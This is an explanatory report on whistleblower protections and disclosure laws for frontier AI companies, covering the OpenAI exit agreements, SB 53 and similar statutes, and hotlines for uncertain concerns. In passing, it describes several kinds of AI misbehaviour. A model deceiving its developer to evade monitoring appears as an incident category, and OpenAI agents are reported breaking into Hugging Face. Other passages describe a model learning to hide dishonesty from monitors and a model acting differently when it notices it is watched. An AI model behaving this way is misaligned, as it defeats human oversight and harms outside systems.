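# Whistleblower protections at AI companies: fixed disclosure rules and hotlines for uncertain concerns

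## What AI employees can report and what stops them

A whistleblower is someone inside an organisation who reports illegal or dangerous conduct to a person who can do something about it. In the standard case, an employee sees the employer break the law and tells the authorities. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* also includes cases where the whistleblower is a contractor, the conduct is dangerous but legal, or the report goes to a manager or a journalist.

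At frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, the textbook case of an employee reporting clear lawbreaking matters less than cases where the conduct is legal or the concern is uncertain. Staff see test results, skipped reviews and hurried launches before any outsider does, and often no statute forbids what they see. Sometimes they have only a vague concern, meaning a worry about safety that they cannot yet tie to a broken rule, a specific event or firm evidence.

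### What must be told, who will listen, who is safe

Suppose an engineer at a frontier developer runs a test and finds that a new model gives real help to someone trying to make a pathogen. If she reports this to a government agency, she is blowing the whistle. Her report is a protected disclosure if the law forbids the company to punish her for it. If the company fires her, demotes her or blocks the sale of her shares for reporting, that is retaliation. A disclosure duty is a rule that requires the company to send the test result to a regulator, whether or not she reports it. An open channel is a phone line she could have called a month earlier, when she had only a few odd transcripts and a bad feeling.

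OpenAI (2026) says it launched its Integrity Line, a 24-hour hotline that takes anonymous reports, in April 2024. The company's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) lets staff use it for any good-faith concern that a product could harm customers, third parties or society. Anthropic lists three internal reporting channels, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025).

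What companies must disclose, who receives employees' reports, and whether those employees are protected are separate questions, and a good answer to one can leave the others unresolved. OpenAI's Integrity Line gives employees somewhere to report, but it doesn't require anyone to disclose anything and only partly settles whether callers are protected. OpenAI promises not to retaliate, but the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that supports insiders, warns in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) that, across the industry, a company policy creates no enforceable right unless it explicitly does so and the employment contract does not take that right away. Protection can also depend on who receives the report. In *Digital Realty*, the US Supreme Court held that the anti-retaliation rule in the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 financial reform law, covers only people who have reported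 to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), so it does not protect an employee who told only her boss.

"Mandated disclosure" is ambiguous because the rule can bind the company or the individual employee. California's SB 53 binds the company by requiring frontier developers to report certain safety incidents to the state. The earlier version of OpenAI's policy (2024) placed a mild duty on employees, under which staff "have a responsibility to speak up" if they suspect or observe misconduct. A company duty, if the company obeys it, gets a test result reported even when a frightened engineer keeps quiet. A personal duty gives her some cover, since she can say she had no choice, but it also means she can get into trouble for staying silent as well as for speaking up.

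### Dangerous but legal

No general federal statute in the US protects private-sector whistleblowers. They rely instead on federal laws for particular industries, such as railways and food, on state statutes, and on court-made rules against firing someone for a reason that violates public policy. Even with a lawyer's help, an employee will often struggle to predict whether the court-made rules will cover her. Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code matters most for AI, because most frontier developers have their headquarters in California.

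According to the text on FindLaw, the law bars an employer from retaliating against an employee who gives information to a government agency, to someone with authority over her, or to a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The employer also may not adopt a policy that prevents her from doing so. "Reasonable cause to believe" is enough to protect her, even if she turns out to be wrong. If she wins in court, the judge can order the employer to pay her legal fees. The law also sets a civil penalty of up to $10,000 for each violation, which goes to her.

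But she must reasonably believe that the information discloses a violation of a statute, or a breach of a local, state or federal rule. The Institute for Law & AI gives an example close to the engineer's, in which a company releases a model even though internal testing shows that, after a little jailbreaking (prompting that gets round its safeguards), it can give extremely effective help to someone making a bioweapon. Unless the release broke some law, section 1102.5 does not protect the tester who reports it. California makes some room for reporting lawful hazards at work. A staff notice at CSU Dominguez Hills, a state university, includes unsafe working conditions among the things a whistleblower may report. That would cover a dangerous laboratory, but not a model that is dangerous only to people outside the workplace.

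Trade secret law can also stop employees from reporting risks that may not be illegal. Section 1102.5 does not stop employers from acting against employees who breach the confidentiality of trade secrets, and a company may well claim that an unpublished test result is a trade secret. Since 2016, the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act has given immunity to people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

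The Institute for Law & AI notes that a law protecting every disclosure about frontier models would let a company collect its rivals' secrets by hiring their staff. Public disclosure of a dangerous capability could also help others reproduce it. These concerns seem to be about where a report goes and how much it reveals, and they give little reason to leave a tester unprotected when she reports privately to a regulator. SB 53 now protects some reports of catastrophic risk, and a proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Congress had not enacted by January 2026, would go further. Disclosure duties also help protect employees, because once a statute requires a company to report something, failing to report it breaks the law, and section 1102.5 then covers an employee who points this out.

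### What an employee stands to lose

Most American employees work "at will", which means their employer can dismiss them at any time for any reason the law does not specifically forbid. Where the whistleblower statutes don't apply, employees usually have little other protection. AIWI cites research by Kohn and colleagues in which people who had reported internally made up over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. This figure shows that keeping a concern inside the company does not guarantee safety, but it cannot give the odds of retaliation for any one report because it leaves out internal reports that never led to a dispute.

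Contracts can also stop employees from speaking. A confidentiality or non-disclosure agreement (NDA) forbids employees to share the company's information. A non-disparagement agreement forbids them to criticize the company, even if they use only public facts. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce such terms against genuine whistleblowers, but employees have to decide whether to speak before they know what a court would do.

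Equity gives employees more to lose if they misjudge whether to report a concern. OpenAI's stock-based pay came to $1.5 million per employee in 2025, according to financial projections described by Quartz. Shares in a private company are hard to sell, so staff typically wait for a tender offer, in which the company lets them sell shares and decides who can take part. Fortune (2026) profiled a former OpenAI researcher who was running his own start-up and still trying not to think about his locked-up equity. For employees from abroad, the right to stay in the country may also depend on the job. A worker on an H-1B visa generally has no more than 60 days after losing a job to find a new sponsor, change status or leave.

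### The OpenAI exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher to forecast AI progress. In 2023 he told Sam Altman, the chief executive, that the company should "pivot to safety". Kokotajlo said that Altman claimed to agree but that little changed. Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024, telling his team that he had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly". The New York Times reported this in an article that the NZ Herald also carried.

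OpenAI's standard exit papers contained a non-disparagement clause, and departing employees who refused to sign risked losing their vested equity, the shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused to sign, even though his vested equity was worth about $1.7 million by his own estimate and made up the vast majority of his net worth. He was ready to lose all of it to stay free to criticise the company, but he was still bound by the confidentiality obligations he had accepted when he joined.

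Vox reporter Kelsey Piper made the terms public in May 2024. Her first report, as quoted by Willison, described a lifelong ban on criticising OpenAI and said that even acknowledging the agreement existed was a breach. Altman apologised the next day. He wrote that the company had never clawed back anyone's vested equity, and that he had not known about the provision but should have.

Vox (2024) then published the documents. One letter gave departing employees 60 days to sign a release if they wanted to keep their equity. In two cases the documents expired after seven days, and OpenAI's representatives resisted when employees asked for more time to find a lawyer. One former employee did not sign and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped mentioning the cancellation of his equity and instead told him that he could not take part in future tender offers unless he signed. This second threat was arguably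 cleverer, because OpenAI could carry it out and still truthfully say that it had not taken back any equity.

Altman's signature was on the holding company's April 2023 incorporation papers, which gave the company wide powers to cancel equity or block its sale, though this does not prove he had read those clauses. But Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, acknowledged to staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier, which was before the press reports.

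OpenAI retreated within a week of the first story. In a memo seen by CNBC and reported by NBC Los Angeles, it told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed. It dropped non-disparagement clauses from its standard papers and released former staff from the old ones, except where the clauses were mutual. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that a majority were released. The company said only that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price in tender offers and that it did not expect this to change.

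According to OpenAI, no one lost any equity units, including Kokotajlo. But Vox reported that most departing employees gave in to the threat and signed.

That July, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that the agreements were illegally restrictive. Grassley (2024), a Republican senator with a long record on whistleblower protection, wrote to Altman asking for the revised agreements and the number of employee requests to disclose information to federal authorities. The SEC enforces securities law and has a rule against contracts that stop people from reporting to it. Because of the legal gap, people worried about AI safety had to go through an agency for investors, where they could point to a broken rule.

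### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter. Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, argued that ordinary whistleblower protections fall short because they "focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. Seven signed by name. All four of the current OpenAI employees signed anonymously. They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

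1. No agreement that bars criticism of the company over risk, and no retaliation by way of vested equity. This asks for protection, and it fits the exit agreements closely.
2. A verifiably anonymous process for raising concerns with the board, with regulators and with an independent organisation that has the relevant expertise. This asks for a channel.
3. A culture of open criticism, in which staff may also take their concerns to the public as long as trade secrets stay safe. This is mostly protection, though it makes the public one of the listeners.
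4. No retaliation against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. This is protection again, but its scope depends on the channel.

In the fourth principle, the signatories accepted that people should first use an adequate anonymous process once one existed, but they wanted to keep the freedom to go public until then. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* reported that OpenAI responded by pointing to its integrity hotline and to a safety committee that included board members. Neither met the second principle, which also asked for a route to regulators and to an independent body.

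Some readers wanted a different letter. In *The Open Letter*, Hammond, a computer scientist who directs a centre for AI safety at Northwestern University, had expected to read about bias, misinformation and loss of control, but found a letter about NDAs. He thought the signatories should speak up and take the consequences: "They can write books." That is a lot to ask of people with most of their savings at stake, and Kokotajlo had already put his at risk. But Hammond had a point about the content, since the letter covers the risks in little more than a sentence. Confidentiality cannot fully explain this, because on the day the letter came out, Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had reportedly fired for leaking, published 165 pages on the dangers of superintelligence.

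Confidentiality does block detail about particular decisions, and Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found that detail missing. It counted only one specific complaint from Kokotajlo in the press coverage. He had told the Times that some OpenAI employees believed a new version of Microsoft's Bing search engine contained the unreleased GPT-4, and that Microsoft tested it in India in 2022 without approval from the safety board the two companies shared. Microsoft denied this. Platformer acknowledged that the confidentiality agreements might explain why the charges felt so thin.

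A compliance officer could easily have set the complaint aside, because it was second-hand and skipping an internal review board is not obviously illegal. But Microsoft later reversed its denial, as two members of Congress, Warren and Trahan, noted in a letter to Altman. Throughout, Microsoft and OpenAI had the records that could settle the matter. Kokotajlo's group wanted lawmakers to regulate the industry, and its open letter complained that AI companies had only weak obligations to share information with governments. However, none of the group's four principles would have required either company to hand over those records.

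## The case for fixed rules on what must be disclosed

Four months after the "Right to Warn" letter, Kokotajlo endorsed a measure the letter had left out, a rule requiring companies to disclose information. He did so in TIME's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), written with Dean Ball, a policy analyst then at the Mercatus Center. The two had disagreed over SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. They argued that democratic debate about AI is impossible while the public and even many experts "have no idea what is being built".

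Under their proposal, a company would tell the public when it first observes a major new capability, as measured by its own safety plan. It would not have to explain how it achieved the capability, and it could report anonymously through the federal AI Safety Institute. It would publish the document describing how it wants its models to behave, which OpenAI calls a model spec and Anthropic calls a constitution. It would also publish its safety cases, its written reasons for thinking a model will not cause a catastrophe. It could redact sensitive details, and no regulator would have to approve the result. The law would protect whistleblowers roughly as the last version of SB 1047 would have done.

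Ball and Kokotajlo want disclosure for different reasons. On *The Cognitive Revolution* podcast episode "AGI Lab Transparency Requirements & Whistleblower Protections", Ball said that AI companies should largely govern themselves for the next couple of years, because he doubts anyone can write good rules for such a period. Kokotajlo wants the government to take over far more of the decisions, and he sees disclosure as groundwork for heavier regulation later. But he agreed that if lawmakers mandate only one thing, it should be disclosure.

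Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* places them in a growing coalition with Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. Anthropic, which such rules would bind, argued in *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* that mandatory safety frameworks and system cards (documents that describe a model's tests and risks at release) could help policymakers judge whether further regulation is warranted. Anthropic's proposed minimum standards would also require each company to describe how employees can raise concerns about its framework. *Total research transparency would be nice*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes furthest, arguing that opening up the research itself would make it far simpler to work out the rules and enforce them.

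### What a named duty does for an employee

Suppose an engineer's test shows that a new AI model could help someone make a pathogen. Without a disclosure rule, she has to argue that the model is too dangerous to release. Her managers may honestly disagree, and no outsider can settle the matter quickly. If a statute requires the company to publish the results of its biological weapons tests, she can check whether the published report includes her result.

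The duty also gives her a rule violation to report, as section 1102.5 requires. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* lists what any employee in California can now report: a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, an incident the company kept from the state, an incomplete transparency report, or a departure from the company's own safety framework.

Under fixed rules, an employee usually shouldn't have to report anything, because a compliance officer with a statutory deadline sends the result as part of his job and nobody risks any equity. This is probably the main attraction of fixed rules, since a system that depends on people willing to risk their equity, as Kokotajlo was, will produce little information.

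Ball and Kokotajlo accept that their version still needs some employees who are willing to speak up. Ball said that without government audits or investigations, whistleblower protections are the way to enforce the disclosure duties. Nathan Labenz, the podcast's host, asked whether this would push companies to weed out anyone likely to talk. Ball said he was betting that many of the perhaps 250 people who really matter at these companies have integrity and are too valuable to lose. Kokotajlo thought it entirely possible that companies would push such people out or keep them away from important decisions.

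His complaint about the Bing test shows what a duty could add. He said on the podcast that GPT-4 wasn't dangerous and that the release in India hurt no one, but he objected that the companies had broken their own procedure and told nobody. SB 53 legally requires a large developer to follow any such procedure it writes into its published framework.

### The duties on the books

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers frontier developers, meaning companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. It places heavier duties on large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

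A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework describing how it tests for catastrophic risk, what safeguards it applies, how it decides to release a model and how it handles the risks of using its models internally. When it releases a model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Smaller frontier developers must publish a report too, but it need only cover basics such as intended uses and supported languages. Large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services (OES) regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, which can cover models the public has never seen.

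SB 53 also bans companies from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how they manage it. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances.

Incident reporting is narrower than it sounds, because three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require that harm has already happened. The first is death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model), the second is death or injury because the developer lost control of the model, and the third is a catastrophic risk that has come true. Only the fourth kind gives early warning, and it covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

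New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 copy much of this. New York uses the same definition of catastrophic risk, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, the enacted text of SB 315, uses the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027, so as of December 2026 only California's is in force.

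Pozza, Scott and White point out in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that New York gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, while California gives them 15 days. California's reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident. Under the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the period can start once the developer knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so a company gains less by investigating slowly.

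Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require an annual independent audit of large developers. Under the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must have no financial interest in the company and gets access to unredacted documents. The framework and audit duties begin in January 2028, a year after the rest of the law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The law firm argues that the three states have created a de facto national standard, since developers will operate their models in all of them. Illinois's penalties match New York's, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

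In the European Union, Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable ones, to report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice gives companies that sign it two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Because a single death is enough to require a report, the European reporting threshold is much lower than the American threshold for catastrophic risk.

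| Law | Who must report | What | To whom | By when | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Safety framework | The public | Yearly review; changes within 30 days | $1 million per violation |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers (risk results: large ones only) | Transparency report | The public | At or before release | $1 million per violation, large developers only |
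| California SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Summaries of internal-use risk assessments | OES | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | $1 million per violation |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | OES; a suitable authority if there is imminent danger to life | 15 days; 24 hours if imminent | $1 million per violation, large developers only |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | New office in the Department of Financial Services; a suitable authority if imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent | $1 million, then $3 million, large developers only |
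| Illinois SB 315 (from 2027) | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | State emergency agency and Attorney General; a suitable authority if imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 (from 2028) | Large frontier developers | Independent audit report, redacted | The public, the agency and the Attorney General | Within 30 days of receiving it | $1 million, then $3 million |
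| EU AI Act | Providers of models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California's SB 53 requires frontier developers with less than $500 million in annual revenue to report incidents, but sets no civil penalty if they don't. Their employees can still report the failure under section 1102.5. For a large developer, a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of annual revenue, so the fine alone is unlikely to change its behavior much.

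### A result missing from the report

Suppose the engineer works for a large frontier developer whose framework commits it to testing whether each new model can help with biological weapons. She runs the test, and the model gives real help. The company releases the model anyway, with a transparency report that covers only the tests that went well. She writes to the Attorney General.

Section 1102.5 protects her if she has reasonable cause to believe that her information discloses a violation. In practice, she should be able to point to grounds for thinking that SB 53's heavier duties apply to her employer, that the model has been released, that her test was one of the assessments under the framework, and that the published report omits the test's result. She can find grounds for most of this because she ran the test herself and the framework and report are on the company's website.

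She does not have to prove that the model is dangerous, that more than 50 people could die, or that anyone hid the result on purpose. She does not have to belong to the safety team. She would not lose the protection just because a later run overturned her result.

The company has some reasonable defenses. SB 53 requires only summaries, so it may be fair to leave out one run among hundreds. The company may also redact what it must to protect trade secrets or public safety, which would probably include details of how a model helped with a pathogen. But it has to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years. If it left out the result without saying so, redaction is a weak defense. If it claimed that the model gave no meaningful help, it may also have broken the ban on false statements. Whether the summary was fair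 is still partly a matter of judgement, but a government lawyer with the test log is much more likely to be able to settle that than whether the model is safe.

Her position is much worse if the company has not yet released the model, because it doesn't have to publish a transparency report until it does. LawAI criticises SB 53 for this kind of gap, since a company that discovers a specific and substantial danger need not tell OES, and the law leaves reporting to a loosely defined group of employees. She would also struggle if the missing document were an incident report, because those go to OES in confidence and she may have no way to check whether the company sent one. LawAI still sees a benefit, since a company that wants to avoid mistaken calls to the Attorney General has a reason to tell its staff when it has reported an incident.

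### Gaps, thresholds and vague promises

Any list covers only the hazards its drafters had in mind. LawAI points out that SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes the risk from a cyberattack that a person directs a model to carry out, however large the attack. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If an intrusion like this injured no one and fell short of catastrophe, it would seem to count as a critical safety incident under SB 53 only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls.

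Kokotajlo gave a subtler example on the podcast. A company finds that its training method has left a model dishonest in some cases, and someone suggests penalising every dishonest answer that the monitors catch until they catch no more. That might make the model honest or just better at hiding its dishonesty. He didn't think a few insiders with conflicts of interest should make this decision alone, and he said he particularly liked the idea of an anonymous hotline to the government.

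Defenders of fixed rules can reply that lists can be expanded and that a duty to report some things doesn't prevent anyone from reporting others. New York's new office may consider additional reporting requirements through rulemaking, without waiting for the legislature each time. California is less flexible because its annual review, due from January 2027, covers which models and developers count as frontier but not the list of incidents. The reply works for hazards that someone has already identified, but it does little to address Kokotajlo's example, where the people involved don't yet know whether anything is wrong.

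Thresholds create a different problem, because companies can arrange their affairs to stay under them. SB 53 closes some obvious routes by counting later fine-tuning towards the computing total and affiliates' revenue towards the $500 million revenue threshold. But in January 2026 LawAI could name only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one. Anthropic and Google were missing, presumably because outsiders did not know how much computing they had used. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes writing the statutes around large AI developers instead of particular models. That should help, since a company can reduce the computing used in a training run more easily than it can hide its size.

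Companies can also change what there is to disclose. Labenz suggested that a developer could stop writing a model spec, train its model to maximise users' ratings, and have nothing to publish. Ball doubted that disclosure rules would push companies far in this direction, because how a model behaves is central to the product. Kokotajlo mostly agreed that this was true for now, but he expected real conflict later, when a method that lets researchers follow a model's reasoning might need three times as much computing as one that doesn't.

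Vague frameworks look like the most serious weakness. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it "approaches" ten topics but doesn't dictate the answers. A company can hardly break a promise to "consider appropriate evaluations", and since a broken promise can bring a fine, its lawyers have reason to prefer such wording. The engineer's case would then fail, because the framework would not have required her test. New York requires companies to describe "in detail" how they handle the same topics, which may help a little, although Morrison Foerster treats the two states' framework requirements as identical.

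Kokotajlo answers that public pressure will raise the standard. For GPT-4, he thought, a safety case could have been a single paragraph explaining that the model was too dumb to take over the world. As models improve, he expects the public to ask harder questions and the company's PR team to go to the researchers for answers. SB 53 gives this some support, because a company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Illinois's auditors will also assess internal controls and recommend improvements, but they will mainly check compliance with the statute, so a framework with few commitments could probably pass.

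Even a complete report may not lead to any action. LawAI notes that OES has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour, and the Attorney General has no clear mandate to step in unless someone has broken the law.

### Proposals in Congress

Federal law could widen these duties or abolish the state versions. The main House bill is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), from Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte. Trahan had earlier pressed Altman about the Bing test. After the Hugging Face attack, another Democrat, Suhas Subramanyam, pushed for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

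By 1 December 2026 Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not signed on to the changes. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that the new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Democrats won both chambers in November, which makes a bill like this more likely to pass. But unpassed bills lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

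S. 5601, from Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand, would use the Pentagon's purchasing power to require disclosure. According to The Vanguard USA (2026), it covers companies with at least $100 million in AI contracts with the Defense Department that have either spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years or use a model from a company that has. These companies would have to report their security measures and any known or suspected material incident affecting the security of their models, and recertify the information at least every 90 days. They would have to report anything that presents an acute national security risk to the Pentagon within 72 hours.

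That trigger covers any "information, incident or development", so it is more open-ended than the states' lists. The spending test also avoids the problem of secret training runs. However, the bill is about security. It would have companies report on how they vet staff and guard against insider threats, and a nervous company might treat an employee who talks to outsiders as such a threat. In October the bill was before the Senate Armed Services Committee, and it has the same January deadline.

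In 2026 Anthropic privately circulated a draft federal bill that would restrict state disclosure rules. Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast and strongly opposes the draft, says it would bar states from requiring AI companies to publish safety plans and tests, get independent evaluations or report incidents. He says this would undo most of the flagship laws in California, New York and Illinois. The draft is awkward for Anthropic, which had campaigned for mandatory transparency, although a company can support mandatory transparency and still want one federal rule instead of several state ones.

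Wiblin also reports Anthropic's response. According to him, its head of federal affairs published a long defence, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded that the company could have handled the matter better and blamed communication. Anthropic also promised to rewrite the pre-emption language. The changes Wiblin describes would let states set standards for evaluators and regulate whether models have kill switches, but neither would obviously restore the states' reporting duties.

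If Congress struck down the state disclosure duties, the engineer's protection would depend largely on what replaced them. Section 1102.5 also covers violations of federal law, so a federal duty to publish test results would protect her about as well as California's does. Without a comparable federal duty, leaving out the result would no longer break any disclosure rule, and she would again have to argue that the model is dangerous.

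## The case for hotlines that take uncertain concerns

Even a perfect disclosure duty would not have helped the engineer a month before her test, when she had only a few strange transcripts. The company had no result to publish yet, so she could not have accused it of leaving one out.

Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar, proposed a hotline for people in the engineer's position in MIT Technology Review's *Why We Need an AI Safety Hotline* (2024). He argued that formal whistleblowing is too large a step for people whose worries are early or uncertain, and that they first need to talk to a neutral expert. The "Right to Warn" letter, three months earlier, had called for somewhere to send concerns, but the engineer isn't ready to send one. She wants to know whether transcripts like hers are normal, and the colleagues best placed to tell her may have built the model.

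*Launching Third Opinion*, written by the founders of a service that puts AI employees' questions to outside experts, describes much the same problem, based on conversations with more than 50 people in the field. At the frontier of research, few people may understand a given concern, and there may be little precedent for what is acceptable. Contacting an outside expert directly can put an employee's position at risk. Often she doesn't want to harm her employer and only wants to know whether her worry is justified. The founders say that such employees can either stop feeling responsible or take a personal risk. An employee who stops feeling responsible may leave a real problem unmentioned, while one who goes to a journalist and turns out to be wrong has hurt her company, and probably her career, without good reason.

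An early call also leaves more time to fix a problem. A concern is much easier to act on if it reaches a competent person during training than if it comes up when SB 53's transparency report is due, because by then the company has a launch it doesn't want to delay. This is probably the best argument for hotlines, though it assumes that the person who answers can tell a serious concern from an idle one.

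### Advice, intake and pattern-spotting

A hotline can advise an employee, take reports for an investigator, or collect weak evidence from many callers to see whether it forms a pattern. A hotline that does one of these well can be bad at the others.

To advise the engineer, a hotline needs people who know her narrow technical subject and don't work for her company. They don't need any power over the company, but they must promise not to act without her consent. If an adviser had to pass on whatever he heard, calling him would be the same as reporting.

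An intake line starts investigations. Its staff have to judge evidence, ask follow-up questions and keep files secure, and someone must have the authority to demand documents. Confidentiality is harder to protect than on an advice line, because an adviser can work from a general question but an investigator wants the transcripts. If only five people had access to them, the company can guess who sent them.

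One strange transcript proves little, but if people on four teams, or at four companies, each report that a model behaves differently when it seems to notice monitoring, somebody should look into it. Spotting such a pattern takes analysts who log calls consistently and keep the records for a long time. They need little authority as long as they can alert someone who has it. But keeping records for a long time puts callers at risk. Third Opinion deletes a conversation after 21 days without activity, which is sensible for an advice service but makes it hard to notice that someone asked the same question months earlier.

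Callers can also benefit from learning that others share their concerns. According to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, the former Uber executive Mark MacGann waited many months to disclose his evidence because he hoped other concerned colleagues would come forward first. GIJN points to Psst.org, a UK-based non-profit that lets insiders store information in a secure digital safe and get help "without having to go full 'whistleblower'". Such a service could in principle tell depositors when someone else has raised the same concern, which might have helped MacGann more than an expert's opinion.

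### Inside the company, under SB 53

SB 53 requires every large frontier developer to run an anonymous internal process for reporting concerns. The engineer has probably heard of it, because employers must give staff clear notice of their rights under the law. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) describes workplace notices and a yearly written notice that employees must acknowledge.

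The process is for "covered employees", the staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI thinks California law also protects other employees who use the process to report a breach of the law, but it is unclear whether companies will give them access. After the engineer submits her report, the company must update her every month and share the disclosures and its responses with its directors every quarter. If she finds the answers inadequate, she can go to the Attorney General or a federal authority, though she could also have gone to them first.

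The quarterly report to directors may be the most useful part of the process, since a manager can't drop a concern without the directors seeing that he did. But the process covers less than a hotline for vague concerns would. An engineer who uses it doesn't need proof, but she must believe in good faith that her information indicates a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53's transparency rules. A few transcripts she can't interpret may not be enough for her to believe that, and a careful engineer would hesitate longest to report them.

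California has no figures yet on how often employees report concerns. From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must produce a yearly report with anonymised totals, according to the statute's text on Counsel Stack. The report will presumably count only concerns that reach the state, so it may not show how often employees use internal processes.

### The EU AI Office's inbox

The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, opened a whistleblower tool in November 2025. According to AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025), the Office welcomes information about possible violations of the Act and about "any other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust". Users don't need definite proof, which makes the tool much closer to an open channel than SB 53's process is. AIWI is enthusiastic about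 the tool and calls it the world's first whistleblowing channel to specialise in AI, though it also advised on the tool's policies.

*Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies among those who can use the tool. They can write in any official EU language and attach documents. Three dedicated staff members receive all reports and need the whistleblower's consent before giving a third party anything that identifies her. She can follow her report's progress and answer questions through a secure inbox without giving her name, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page. The Office confirms receipt within seven working days and tells her within fourteen whether the case falls within its powers. It promises to tell her within three months, or six in exceptional cases, what it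 has done.

Outsiders face more restrictions. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) notes that anyone who uses the Office's separate complaints tool must give identification and contact details. The tool also excludes complaints about the duties of general-purpose model providers. Companies that build on such a model can complain about its provider through another channel, but otherwise the Office depends heavily on insiders for tips about these duties.

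The AI Office's deadlines are reasonable for an investigation but slow for advice. If the model launches in four weeks, the engineer would probably have learned by then only that she had written to the right office. AIWI hopes insiders will also use the tool to find out whether they should be concerned, and one insider in its 2025 survey said a dedicated channel would "help normalize and institutionalize whistleblowing". One supportive comment doesn't show that people will use the tool, and the Commission's page has no figures on how many have.

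### Third Opinion's experts

Third Opinion comes closest to what Frazier proposed. Its founders, who then called their organization OAISIS and later renamed it AIWI, launched the service in December 2024. In the OAISIS (2024) press release, co-founder Karl Koch said that without a safe way to get an outside opinion, AI staff are "left wondering if their concerns are warranted".

AIWI's *Third Opinion* page explains the process with a fictional employee called Tom. His company doesn't publish its model evaluations. Tom thinks this may be wrong for a company of its size but suspects he is overreacting. On his own computer, he connects through Tor, a network that hides a user's location, and asks whether his company should publish its evaluations. The service stores no email address, so it cannot notify him of a reply, and he has to log back in two days later to check for one.

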